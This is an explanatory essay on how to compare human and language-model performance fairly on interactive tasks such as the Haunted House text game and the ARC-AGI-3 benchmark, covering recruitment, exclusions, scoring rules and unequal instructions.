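# Comparing humans and language models fairly on interactive tasks

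## What is compared, and a small game that shows the problems

Researchers who want to know how well language models reason often give the same task to a group of people and several models, and report which side did better. (A language model is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text a user supplies. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models.) This is fairly simple with a written exam, because everyone gets the same questions and a marker counts the right answers. Games are harder, because they run over many moves, some players may know more about the game beforehand, and a model needs extra software to play. Any of these can change the score.

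In an interactive task, each move changes what the player sees next, so the player must gather information as well as use it. Walking through a maze in the dark is interactive, but solving the same maze printed on paper is not. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab make this distinction for tests of spatial ability. In a passive test the model analyses a fixed log of observations, while in an active test it must also decide where to move, which way to look and when it has gathered enough information.

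A player can be better at using information than at gathering it, or the reverse. In *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) tested people and a range of models on a task that separates collecting evidence from drawing a conclusion from it, and compared both groups with near-optimal play. Letting the models reason at length before answering made them much better at drawing conclusions but only modestly better at choosing what evidence to collect. A single score for a game combines these two skills, so a low score alone does not show which one was weak.

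### How a language model plays a text game

Text games are the easiest interactive tasks to give a language model, since the game and the model both use text. *Zork* (1977) prints a description of a place, such as an open field west of a white house. The player types a command such as "go north", and the game prints what happens next. According to *Playing With AI* (2026), the player must, among other things, remember how the locations connect, what they are carrying and which puzzles they have already solved.

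A person needs only a screen and a keyboard for this. A model needs a second program around it, because a model by itself takes in text, returns text and keeps nothing between one call and the next. The basic loop goes like this:

1. The program sends the model the rules, the game's opening text and a request for a move.
2. The model returns some text, which may contain reasoning and should contain a move.
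3. The program picks out the move and passes it to the game.
4. The game returns a new description. The program adds the move and the description to the earlier text and sends the whole history back to the model.

The surrounding program is the harness. It shows the model the game, passes on its moves, and controls what it remembers and which tools it has. In its textbook definition, *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) treats a language model that acts in the world as the sum of the model and the harness. A model's score on a game therefore measures both together. If the harness drops the oldest messages to save space, a warning from the third move is gone by the thirtieth, and the model has no other memory of it.

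Including the full history does not solve everything either. Van Duijn and colleagues write that when someone prompts a model to play the opening of a board game against itself, pieces may appear and vanish between moves, and the model may give a plausible reason for a move that would suit a different position. They also describe a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model writes out a correct method for solving a problem and then makes errors when applying it. The practical fix is to have an ordinary program run the method. They add that people have a similar problem, since someone who can explain long division well may still make a mistake when dividing 12,345 by 42.

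### Performance and competence

If people win a game more often than models do, they may have an ability that the models lack, but the scores alone don't show this. Psychologists who study infants and animals have long dealt with this problem, and *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that people who compare humans with machines should borrow the psychologists' solution.

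The solution starts from the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when prompted to use that knowledge. A native English speaker who blurts out "swimmed" still knows the past tense of "swim", but an English speaker who cannot follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge to do so. We cannot tell from a failure alone whether the knowledge is missing.

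Firestone gives one case in which a failure was misleading and one in which it was not. Babies drop their favourite toys, but this may be because they have poor control of their hands, not because they don't know that unsupported objects fall. Psychologists therefore used a test that didn't depend on hand control. They showed babies puppet shows in which objects either rested on a surface or floated in the air, and the babies stared longer at the floating ones, as if surprised. In the second case, chimpanzees raised near English speakers do not learn to speak, but their vocal tract may be wrong for it, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. Because the difference remained after the researchers removed the obstacle, the claim that chimpanzees lack the ability is much stronger.

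Firestone proposes that experimenters comparing people with machines put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or give each side a version of the task that suits it. His examples come mainly from image recognition. Some networks label patterns of visual noise as "crossword puzzle", which is less absurd than it looks, because the network must choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels too, the people agreed with the machines more often than chance.

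The same reasoning can also confirm a difference. In another experiment he discusses, nine image networks performed at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. Neither eyesight nor answer format could explain this gap, so he accepts it as a deep difference, at least for networks of that design.

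Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define performance and competence without referring to knowledge, so the distinction can apply to a language model even if it does not "know" anything in the ordinary sense. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. These definitions suit games well because a game has its own standard of success.

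But it leaves open what counts as "ideal conditions". Giving a player a notepad seems reasonable, but a program that works out the safe squares and prints them would be doing the task itself. The experimenter has to say where, between these two, help stops revealing an ability and starts replacing it. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, warns that researchers can interpret the same competence differently and then mistake a disagreement about what matters for a disagreement about facts.

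A comparison can go wrong in two opposite ways. Anthropomorphic bias means crediting a model with human abilities on too little evidence, for instance taking one lucky escape from a maze as proof of an internal map. Anthropocentric bias means judging models by human standards without good reason. Millière and Rathkopf think researchers watch for the first far more than for the second.

They describe two forms of anthropocentric bias. One is to treat every failure as a missing ability, when something else the test demands may have caused it. In a study they discuss, Hu and Frank tested whether models track grammar by asking which of two sentences was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". They also compared the probabilities the model assigned to each sentence, without asking it a question. The direct comparison often gave better results, so answering the question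 required more than knowing the grammar. The other form of bias is to dismiss a success because the model reached it in a way humans don't. A model with a general procedure for addition can add even if no person adds that way, whereas a model with only a huge table of memorised sums can't, because it has no way to deal with a new one.

A third mistake is to hold models to a standard that people also fail to meet. Buckner calls this "anthropofabulation", the habit of scoring animals or machines against an inflated picture of human ability. It led some animal researchers, for example, to test human subjects in the lap of a familiar caregiver but chimpanzees with strangers behind Plexiglas. They saw no problem with the difference because they assumed human success didn't depend on such things.

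The obvious remedy is to measure people. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) did so for nine standard AI tests and found that its 117 participants agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time on average. On a test of whether a remark is supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Many of these tests ask for judgements about morals, humour or social life, so part of the disagreement probably reflects doubtful answer keys. That problem is smaller in games that the player either wins or loses, but people lose those quite often too.

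### The rules of Haunted House

In *Haunted House*, Puppart, Paltmann and Aru (2025) built a text game to compare people and language models on model-based reasoning, which here means keeping a map of the house in mind and updating it as clues arrive. The game is small enough to work through by hand. The rules below come from the project's README, as reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms in *Haunted house* (2024). The README was written at the planning stage, so the game that people eventually played may differ in places.

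The house has nine rooms in a square. Letters mark the columns and numbers mark the rows:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | A1 | B1 | C1 (start and exit) |
| **2** | A2 | B2 | C2 |
| **3** | A3 | B3 | C3 |

One room holds a ghost and a different room holds a key. The player starts in C1, has to find the key, and then has to get out through the door in C1. Players can move one room at a time and never diagonally, so the only possible first moves are to B1 and C2. They know the size and layout of the house but not what the rooms contain. The ghost stays where it is unless the game announces otherwise. On entering a room the player may see one of these messages:

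- "There's a ghost nearby": the ghost is next door, in a room that the player could enter on the next move.
- "There's a ghost and a key nearby": one door leads to the ghost and another leads to the key.
- "You found the key".
- "Game over": the player has walked into the ghost's room.
- Some other message that the player must keep in mind. The README gives no wording for these.

The game gives no message when the key is next door without a ghost. Taken literally, silence therefore means that no ghost is next door, though the key could still be there.

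To see how the clues combine, suppose the ghost is in B2, in the middle of the house, and the key is in B3. The player moves from C1 to B1 and sees the ghost warning. B1 has doors to A1, B2 and C1, and C1 was safe, so the ghost is in A1 or B2. A careful player doesn't guess between them, but goes back to C1 and tries C2, where the ghost warning appears again. From C2 the ghost could be in B2 or C3, and only B2 fits both warnings. Since neither warning mentioned a key, the key is not in A1 or C3, which leaves A2, A3 and B3. The player goes through C3 to B3, finds the key, and walks back the same way, for a total of eight moves.

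These steps are not difficult. The player has to remember two messages, know which rooms are adjacent, and understand why to walk back to a room that holds nothing new. If the ghost doesn't move, a safe route always exists, because removing any single room from the grid leaves the other eight connected. Someone who knew the layout would need at most eight moves to fetch the key and return to C1. But the first move might end the game without any mistake by the player, because no rule in the README keeps the ghost out of B1 and C2, and the README doesn't specify whether the starting room gives a warning.

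The experimenters chose text because a model given pictures might fail by misreading the image, and they would then learn nothing about its reasoning. Text also forces every player to build the map internally. In Firestone's terms, the README's plan removes one performance obstacle for models in advance, but it may add one for people, who rarely have to find their way around a building from sentences alone.

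### The results and what they leave open

In Study 1, 31 of the 98 people who played escaped (31.6%). Seven language models made 140 attempts, where an attempt is one play of the game from start to finish by one person or one fresh copy of a model. Only one of the 140 succeeded, and it was by Claude 3 Opus. Puppart and colleagues add that preliminary results for OpenAI's o3-mini-high looked better, though still below the human level. In Study 2, the researchers analysed the moves of 29 people and of models, and found that the models often made random or illogical moves and that people did so less often.

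The gap is large, but most of the people failed too, while the models almost always failed. Of the 98 people, 67 did not get out of the nine-room house, and few psychologists would conclude that those 67 were unable to picture a three-by-three grid. They may have skimmed a message, lost interest or walked into the ghost by bad luck. Anyone who accepts such explanations for people has to at least consider them for models, and then look for evidence that would distinguish a missing ability from a lesser obstacle.

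The scores also describe models from 2024 and early 2025, and later models have done well on related problems. In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 80 to 86% of mazes between five-by-five and seven-by-seven in one text format, with step-by-step reasoning. A maze is a different task from a house with a hidden ghost, so this result doesn't show how well that model would do in Haunted House, but it is a reason not to quote one escape in 140 as a fact about language models in general. The study's design remains much more relevant than its scores because every later comparison faces the same choices.

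The first of those choices is who plays. The study's abstract gives the number of people but not how the researchers found them, whether they were paid, or how familiar they were with such puzzles. The README mentions only a plan for at least 20 participants. A third of the people in the study escaped, but a different group might have done much better or worse.

The players' instructions may also have affected the results. The README describes moves in two ways, as commands such as "up" or "down" and as the code of the next room. If the game expected "C2" and a player answered "down", the player would have got the format wrong even with an accurate mental map. Neither the README nor the abstract contains the prompts that the models received, so we can't tell from them whether this happened, or whether people and models had the same instructions.

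How often each player played also matters. Study 1 counts people for the humans and attempts for the models, and the abstract does not state whether a person could try again. A person who played the same layout twice would have an advantage over a fresh copy of a model, because the person would remember where the ghost was.

The last question is what the errors mean. Study 2 depends on the terms "random" and "illogical", but the abstract doesn't define them. In the invented layout above, a player who walks from B1 into the ghost has taken a needless risk, because visiting C2 first would have resolved the uncertainty. A player who meets the ghost on the first move has done nothing wrong, but sees the same message when the game ends.

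## Choosing the human players and the human score

A human score depends on who played, so researchers need to decide what they want to claim before they recruit anyone. Suppose a new model escaped from Haunted House in half of its attempts, against 31.6% for the people in Study 1. To claim that the model is better than the average adult, the researchers would need a representative sample of adults and an average that includes everyone who gave up or misread the rules. To claim that it is better than a motivated novice, they would need players who are new to the game and have a reason to try, and a typical result for those players. They would need only a few successes to claim that people can escape at all, and Study 1 already has 31.

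The same data can support a low or a high human score, depending on whether the score is people's average success rate or the share of puzzles that at least one person solved. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) tested people on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles from 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The researchers paid 1,729 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to try a random handful of the 800 public puzzles, with up to three tries at each. The average success rate on the harder half of the puzzles was 64.2%, but 790 of the 800 puzzles were solved by at least one person.

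LeGris and colleagues explain this with the distinction between performance and competence. They write that their averages describe what workers on that website usually achieve at that rate of pay, not human ability in general. Different pay, more time pressure or a broader group might have produced other numbers. They think a measure of whether anyone can solve a puzzle may last better. But that measure rises with the number of people who try. If one person in twenty can solve a puzzle, a group of ten contains a solver 40% of the time and a group of a hundred more than 99% of the time.

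For interactive tasks the novice is often the most useful standard, because learning how the game works is part of what the task tests. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang et al., 2025) studied more than 1,000 people on 121 board games, most of them unfamiliar relatives of tic-tac-toe. Of the several programs compared with the participants, the one that best matched how people judged a new game looked only one move ahead, and rated moves higher if they advanced its own line or blocked its opponent's. It matched people better than programs that searched deeply and than one that moved at random. A human score from practised players would therefore measure a different kind of play, not just stronger play.

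### Who plays, and how many of them

Many human scores come from the people who were easiest to recruit. The players in *RoTA-Bench* (2026), an interactive test of three-dimensional reasoning, were undergraduates, and the researchers plan to test other people later. According to *VISTA* (2026), the human score for Baby Vision, a set of visual questions, comes from 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree. Either group is acceptable if the researchers write "undergraduates" or "graduates" in the conclusion rather than "humans".

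Recruitment websites reach a wider range of people, but their users have chosen to take part in studies and some have taken part in thousands. For *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) recruited players for a persuasion game through one such site, Prolific. They admitted only people in the United States with 1,000 to 10,000 earlier submissions and an approval rate of at least 95%. These players know how to read instructions, which is an advantage in any text game.

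A game's developers are the easiest players to recruit, but their scores are the least informative. A developer of Haunted House knows the wording of every message and may remember where the ghost is. LeGris and colleagues regard AI researchers, including the inventor of the ARC puzzles, as a biased sample, in contrast to their own randomly assigned web workers. Developers and their colleagues can still check that a game works. The developers of ARC-AGI-3, the large benchmark described below, tried each prototype on their own team before testing it on outsiders.

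The number of people researchers need also depends on the claim. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people checked the original private ARC puzzles, scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every one. This is good evidence that people can solve the puzzles, but it gives almost no information about how the average adult would score. The 64.2% in H-ARC, though it comes from different puzzles, suggests that the average is a good deal lower.

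In Haunted House, 31 of 98 people escaped, which gives a 95% interval for the success rate of about 23% to 41%. If six of 20 participants had escaped (20 is the minimum in the README), the interval would have been about 15% to 52%. With four escapes in ten plays, it would be 17% to 69%. These intervals account only for chance in who took part. They don't correct for recruiting the wrong kind of people, which a larger sample wouldn't fix.

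They also assume that each result comes from a different person. The 400 human runs in *RoTA-Bench* are four passes over 100 tasks. In general, 400 runs could come from 400 people or from four. With only four, each person would get far more practice, and one unusually good player would affect a quarter of the data.

The average can also mislead. In a game designed by Moore and colleagues, the player tries to make a computer-controlled partner choose one of three proposals by revealing some facts and holding back others. In the harder version, the player must first ask what the partner knows and wants. People won 29% of those games, but their individual win rates fell into two clusters, with hardly anyone near 29%. Some never won in up to five games, while others won often, and a few won every time. In an easier version that displayed the partner's knowledge and wishes on the screen, people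 won only 22% of games, so the extra information did not help them. A reader who saw only the averages might conclude that most people have a slight ability to do this, when some people could do it and others could not, or did not try.

### The ARC-AGI-3 human study

ARC-AGI-3 is the third benchmark in the series that began with the ARC puzzles, and the first interactive one. The ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026. It consists of 135 games on a grid of coloured cells. Nobody explains the rules or the goal to the player, who has to work them out by pressing keys or clicking on cells. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The 110 private games are harder for both people and models than the 25 public ones.

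ARC Prize has published two figures for the number of people it tested. Its technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports 486 participants, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, including games that did not make the final selection. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, which announced the release of the public human data, reports 458. ARC Prize does not explain the difference, so anyone who quotes the 2,893 attempts should use the participant figure from the same paper, 486.

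The participants were members of the public who came to a testing centre in San Francisco for a 90-minute session. ARC Prize did not select them for any skill or try to match them to the population. They played a series of games under what ARC Prize calls "first-run" conditions, meaning that each person played each game only once and had never played it before. They could restart their current level but could not return to a finished one. Staff prompted them to wrap up after 20 minutes on a game, and they had to stop after 30.

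Each person received $115 to $140 for the session, or roughly $77 to $93 an hour, plus $5 for every game solved. H-ARC paid web workers $10 for a task that took 23 to 29 minutes on average, plus $1 if they had solved a randomly chosen puzzle and described their solution adequately. Each worker had five puzzles, so solving one more raised expected pay by about 20 cents. Moore and colleagues paid $15 an hour plus $1 for each win. None of these teams varied the pay for the same game, so we don't know how much the money changed the results. A researcher could find out by offering a larger bonus to a random half of the players.

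The form of the bonus may matter as much as its size. ARC Prize paid per solved game within a fixed 90 minutes, so the best way to earn more was to leave a hard game quickly and look for an easy one. A small number of participants rushed through the games and abandoned the difficult ones. The researchers removed their sessions and attributed the behaviour to a misunderstanding of the incentive, but these participants may have understood it correctly.

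Weaker versions of the same behaviour probably remain in the data. The median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes and the median successful one 8.1 minutes, although everyone had at least 20 minutes, so most failures ended long before time ran out. We can't tell how many of these players would have solved the game if they had kept trying, but their results are poor evidence that they couldn't solve it.

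### What "100% solvable" means

ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of about ten people completed all its levels. If fewer did, the game went back to its developer for changes. ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games follows from this rule, and means that at least two people solved each game.

This rule lets through some games that most people would fail. If each player has a 20% chance of solving a game, at least two of ten players will solve it 62% of the time. If the chance is only 10%, the game will still pass 26% of the time. The rule is a sensible way to remove broken or impossible games, but it does not show that a typical person can solve the rest.

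The public data give a much better idea of that. ARC Prize lists the number of plays and solutions for each of the 25 public games. In total, players solved the games in 145 of 342 first plays, or 42%. One game, lp85, accounts for 54 of those plays and has a success rate of only 28%, which lowers the overall rate slightly. If every game counts equally, the average is 45%.

The games also differ a lot in difficulty. All ten people who played r11l solved it, while only two of 14 solved bp35. In 15 of the 25 games, more than half of the players failed to finish. But finishing is a strict standard because it requires completing every level, so a player who "failed" may have understood most of the game. In bp35, the ten best players all completed at least six of the nine levels.

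We should also not use 42% as the human figure for the private games, on which ARC Prize scores the models. Those games are harder, so the human rate on them is probably lower.

### How ARC-AGI-3 turns moves into a score

The official score measures how many moves a player needs, not just whether the player finishes. For each level, ARC Prize sets a human baseline, which is a human result against which it measures a model. It then calculates:

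level score = (human baseline moves ÷ model's moves)²

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives examples for a baseline of 10 moves. A model that also takes 10 moves scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. A level that the model does not finish scores zero. A model that beats the baseline can get at most 115% for the level. (In the technical paper the equation applies the limit before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the text around it also gives 115%.)

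The score for a game is a weighted average of its level scores, where level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. In a game with five levels, the weights add up to 15, so a model that finishes only the first four can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%, however few moves it uses. The final score is the average over all games.

At launch, the baseline was the second-lowest number of moves a first-time player needed to finish the level. The Decoder reported that a model using fewer moves earned nothing extra. ARC Prize later changed the baseline to the median number of moves among players who finished the level. When the number of finishers is even, it uses the higher of the two middle values, so with four finishers the baseline is the third-lowest number of moves.

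An invented level shows what these choices do. Suppose ten people play it. Four finish, in 20, 30, 40 and 60 moves, and the other six give up. The original baseline is 30 moves and the new one is 40. If we score the people as though they were models, we get:

| Player | Original rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes in 20 moves | 100% | 115% |
| Finishes in 30 moves | 100% | 115% |
| Finishes in 40 moves | 56% | 100% |
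| Finishes in 60 moves | 25% | 44% |
| Each of the six who give up | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all ten | 28% | 37% |

A model that needs 40 moves now scores 100% and appears to be level with humans, even though it did better than seven of the ten people. The median of all ten can't be expressed as a number of moves, because the typical player didn't finish. Counting only finishers biases the baseline because the people who found the level hardest have no effect on it.

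The bias probably grows during a game, since a player must finish one level to reach the next. In the public game g50t, at least ten of the 14 players completed the second level, but only three completed the seventh and last. The baseline for the last level, which counts most, therefore comes from three unusually successful people. The new rule doesn't change that baseline either, because with two or three finishers the median as ARC Prize defines it is still the second-best player's result. In five of the 25 public games, only two or three players finished the last level.

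Other researchers count every player, including those who did badly. AI GameStore, another collection of games, has human results from 106 people recruited through Prolific, and *VISTA* uses the median score of everyone who played each game. The median is closer to how a typical player performs, but when most people fail a game, its human score is very low and easy for a model to beat.

### The dispute over the score

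Critics of ARC-AGI-3 objected first to its headline claim that humans solve 100% of the games while the best models score below 1%. The human figure is the share of games that at least two people solved, while the model figure measures efficiency relative to the second-best human player, with a squared penalty. The people would not have scored 100% on efficiency either, and ARC Prize has not included their average in the headline. The critics added that the second-best of ten people is not an ordinary person, and that squaring makes moderately slow play look terrible. For example, someone who needs one and a half times as many moves as the second-best player scores 44%.

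ARC Prize has given reasons for most of these choices. It squares the ratio because otherwise a model that used twice as many moves as a person would still get half marks, and a program that tried everything could score fairly well. It gives early levels little weight because a player can sometimes get through them by accident. It stopped using the second-best player as the baseline partly because that player may have been lucky. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice without enough information, and a wrong choice ruled out the shortest route. A single lucky person could then set a standard that good reasoning couldn't reach. ARC Prize reports that the new baseline and the higher limit together raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

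These are good reasons for a score that compares models and discourages blind search. But the critics are right that 100% is not the score of an average person. The simplest remedy is to publish the official score alongside the share of games and levels that people and models completed.

But the scoring did not cause the gap of March 2026. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of moves on a level. A level finished just inside that limit earns (1/5)², or 4%, so a model that finished every level would score at least about 4% overall. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, so it completed at most about an eighth of the levels, weighted by importance, while people completed 42% of the public games in full.

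The limit on moves may have lowered the models' scores a little more than ARC Prize assumes. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect negligible because finishing a level after that many moves would earn almost nothing. That is true of the level itself, but a model that the limit stops on level 2 also can't play level 3, where it might have done better. People had a time limit instead and could make as many moves as they liked within it.

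By September 2026 the result had reversed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer moves per level. Its overall score was either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness. The baseline's bias towards players who finished strengthens the conclusion that the model has overtaken the people tested, because a model that beats the finishers has also beaten those who gave up. The same bias is unfair to a model that falls short of the baseline, since that model may still be better than the average participant.

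### Screening and exclusions

Researchers have good reasons to exclude some participants. Someone who clicks at random to collect the fee provides no information about what people can do. But removing such participants tends to raise the human score, so it matters how researchers decide whom to remove.

Researchers can exclude some people before the game starts. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) recruited people through Prolific to play the public ARC-AGI-3 games while thinking aloud. Participants first had to pass an attention check, which was a level of a game. This removes people who aren't trying, but also some who are trying and find such games difficult. The final dataset contains 144 plays by 64 people, and every play was successful. Liu and colleagues use the data to study how people reach a solution, which is a suitable use, but the data can't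 be used to estimate how often people succeed. They are also unsuitable for comparing efficiency, because the instructions put detailed talking ahead of speed, and the average play took about 950 moves.

Other rules are applied after the game, based on how the person behaved. Moore and colleagues dropped games in which a player wrote fewer than ten characters per message, spent less than five seconds per turn or left before the end. The first two rules don't directly select winners, because a careful player can pass both and still lose. Dropping people who leave is riskier, since people often leave because they are losing.

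Rules that exclude players based on their results have the strongest effect on the human score. Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, had people play five short video games each and compared their learning with a computer model's. To make sure participants were engaged, they excluded anyone who completed no levels in three or more of the five games. This rule would also exclude someone who tried but was very bad at video games. Some of the games were hard even for the remaining players. In avoidGeorge, which demands quick planning, the median player completed no levels.

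In this case the rule hardly mattered. Colas and colleagues recruited 122 people and kept 120, and removing two people out of 122 can't raise an average success rate by more than 1.6 percentage points. On a harder game, the same kind of rule could change the conclusion. If the Haunted House researchers had dismissed 20 of their 67 losing players as careless, the success rate would have risen from 31.6% to 39.7% without anyone playing better. Dismissing 36 would have raised it to 50%.

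The definition of an attempt can also exclude some plays. The ARC-AGI-3 study counted a play of a game as an attempt only if it had more than 30 actions and lasted less than 30 minutes. If someone pressed a few keys and moved on, that play was left out rather than counted as a failure. This may help explain why the 2,893 attempts come to only about six per person, although participants went through about nine games in a session.

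When people drop out, researchers can calculate how much the missing results could change the human score. In H-ARC, 242 of the 946 people on the harder puzzles did not complete all their tasks. LeGris and colleagues reported an average of 64.2%, and calculated that it would be 55.9% if these people had failed every task they skipped and 68.9% if they had solved them all. They point out that neither extreme is realistic, since people also leave because they run out of time or their computer fails. But no assumption about the missing tasks would bring the average near 80%.

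The same approach works for exclusions. Researchers can fix the rule before they see any results, report the human score with and without the excluded people, and treat the models' attempts the same way. If a person is excluded as "not engaged" after ten careless moves in a row, a model's attempt with ten such moves should be excluded too. Otherwise, the comparison is between only the most careful people and all of the models' attempts.

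### When participants use AI

Participants in online studies can also ask a chatbot for the answer. This is particularly easy in a text game. Someone playing Haunted House at home could copy each message into ChatGPT and type back the move it suggests, and the researchers would record the result as human.

A simple calculation shows what this does to a comparison. Let *h* be the success rate of people who play unaided, *m* the success rate of the model, and *c* the share of participants who let the model play for them. The measured human score is then

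(1 − *c*) × *h* + *c* × *m*

and the measured gap between people and the model is (1 − *c*) × (*h* − *m*). Suppose unaided people escape 30% of the time and a fifth of the participants hand the game to a model. If the model escapes 1% of the time, as the models in Study 1 did, the human score falls to 24%. If the model escapes 90% of the time, the human score rises to 42%. The measured gap is a fifth too small in both cases. So as models improve, the same cheating stops lowering human scores and begins to raise them.

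In practice, some people will ask a chatbot for help only when they are stuck, and those who ask may be weaker players than those who don't. The usual checks on effort are of limited use here. The five-second minimum in the persuasion game catches people who rush, but it misses people who copy a message into another window and wait for a reply, because that takes longer than five seconds. A chatbot can also pass a check that requires the participant to read a sentence and follow an instruction.

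Watching people play is a more reliable way to check that they aren't using a chatbot. The ARC-AGI-3 participants played in a testing centre, where staff could watch them. Liu and colleagues recorded their online participants' speech together with their moves. Someone who is only relaying a chatbot's instructions would find it hard to produce a convincing commentary full of guesses and changes of mind. Both methods cost more than an ordinary online study, and speaking aloud may also change how people play. A cheaper option is to run a small supervised group alongside a large online one, with the same game and pay, and check whether their scores are similar.

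## Giving people and models the same instructions and practice

Giving people and models the same written instructions does not guarantee that they get the same information, because people learn about a task from much more than the text. They may watch a demonstration, play a practice round or ask the experimenter what a rule means. A text box on the screen also shows them where to type. A model often has only the text, which may not specify whether to answer with one word or a paragraph.

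In *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026), players build scenes and try to guess a hidden rule. People first completed a full guided game, with on-screen notes explaining the controls and rules. The researchers left this game out of the analysis, but people could still use what they had learned from it. Liu and colleagues gave people up to ten minutes on a practice game, which they had to beat before continuing.

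Even a careful attempt at equal instructions can leave small differences. *DiG-bench* (2026) told both people and models that they would have to discover the rules of each game, and explained the system of levels and lives. The text for people also recommended pen and paper and warned that the game would make no sense at first. That warning may lead people to keep going for longer when they are confused.

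### A gap that two sentences reversed

The clearest case of unequal preparation comes from a grammar test. Lampinen (2024), in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, re-examined a finding that language models handle nested sentences less reliably than people. A nested sentence has one clause inside another, as in "The actors that the boy behind the daughters interrupts are famous". To choose "interrupts" over "interrupt", the reader has to recognize that the verb's subject is "boy", even though the nouns on either side of it are plural. The models had the most difficulty with this plural-singular-plural pattern.

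The earlier finding came from Lakretz and colleagues, who tested people in 2021 and models in 2022. People looked for grammatical errors in Italian sentences. Each session began with 40 practice trials, which used different words from the test, and people got feedback after every trial. The models got no instructions, examples or feedback. The researchers gave them the start of an English sentence and checked which verb form they assigned a higher probability. On the hardest pattern, the models did worse than chance. Lampinen points out that each procedure was normal in its own field.

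He then tested Chinchilla, a large model from Google DeepMind, with and without a few correct sentences in front of each question. The shorter prompt had two sentences, such as "The computer that the children build is fancy". The longer one had eight, and only one or two of them were as complex as the test sentences. None used the hardest pattern or shared nouns, verbs or prepositions with the test.

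| Text before the question | Chinchilla's errors on the hardest pattern |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.8% |
| Two example sentences | 19.2% |
| Eight example sentences | 15.8% |

Guessing would give a 50% error rate. A figure caption in the paper gives error rates below 10% for every pattern with eight examples, but the results table gives 15.8% for this one. With two examples, Chinchilla made fewer errors than people on every pattern. A model a tenth of its size also beat people when given the same prompts. When Lampinen made the sentences harder by adding another level of nesting, Chinchilla's error rate rose to 38.7%, still lower than people's on the easier sentences.

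He also reanalyzed the human data, looking at the first time each person saw a pattern after the training. On the hardest pattern, people made errors 53.7% of the time, about the same as guessing. Only 55 people completed the experiment, so the 95% interval runs from about 41% to 66%, and they may have been slightly better than chance. Their errors seemed to fall with repetition, but each person saw the pattern only five times and the trend was not quite statistically significant.

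The original gap was therefore poor evidence that models lack the ability. Chinchilla's error rate fell from 92% to 19% when only the prompt changed, so it must already have been able to process most of these sentences. But the reversal doesn't prove that models are better at grammar than people. People and the model still worked in different languages, and people could wait until the end of a sentence before reporting an error, while the model had to choose the verb at once. Chinchilla had also trained on far more text than anyone could read, so its success doesn't show that it could learn grammar from as little language as a child hears.

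### Do examples teach the task?

Lampinen thinks the example sentences mainly showed Chinchilla what kind of text it was continuing, though a critic could argue that they taught it the skill the test was meant to measure. Chinchilla learned to continue all sorts of writing from the internet, including jokes and hurried forum posts with bad grammar, and a test sentence without examples gives no sign that careful English is expected. He compares testing a model without examples to shouting a question at a stranger on the street.

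To test this, he replaced the nested examples with eight sentences without nesting, such as "The singers know that the violinist plays". Chinchilla still made far fewer errors than people on the hardest pattern. Its errors fell a little further as he swapped nested examples back in, so most of the improvement did not depend on seeing nested sentences.

Another of his experiments gives the critic some support. Asking Chinchilla to complete the sentences "carefully and with correct grammar" made almost no difference. Introducing the sentences as a famous linguist's examples of difficult but correct grammar helped much more, but the model still did worse than chance on the hardest pattern. This introduction should have been enough if Chinchilla had only needed to know that the text was grammatical. However, Chinchilla was not trained to follow instructions, and Lampinen expected that models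 with such training might benefit more from instructions.

The better reply is that people had been taught too, with 40 trials and constant feedback. Researchers can compare what people and models do after practice or without it, but both should be tested under the same condition. The original study compared trained people with unprepared models, so it did neither. Examples do not always close the gap, however. In a later study that Lampinen cites, on reasoning about the properties of objects, examples helped some models more than others, but the models remained less reliable than people.

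### Instructions in games

Giving examples is riskier in a game, because working out how to play may be part of the test. Written instructions are a milder form of help, and Gerrits measured their effect on models playing *Zork* in *Playing With AI*. The basic prompt told the model only that it was playing *Zork* and should reply with commands. The detailed prompt, which Gerrits took from the original manual, listed useful commands, explained how to fight and told the model to collect treasures and put them in a trophy case.

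The manual made no visible difference. With either prompt, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google earned on average less than 10% of the 350 possible points. But each model played only five times with each prompt, and Gerrits acknowledges that this is too few to rule out an effect. (He reports 40 attempts in total, although six versions of the models, two prompts and five attempts each would make 60.)

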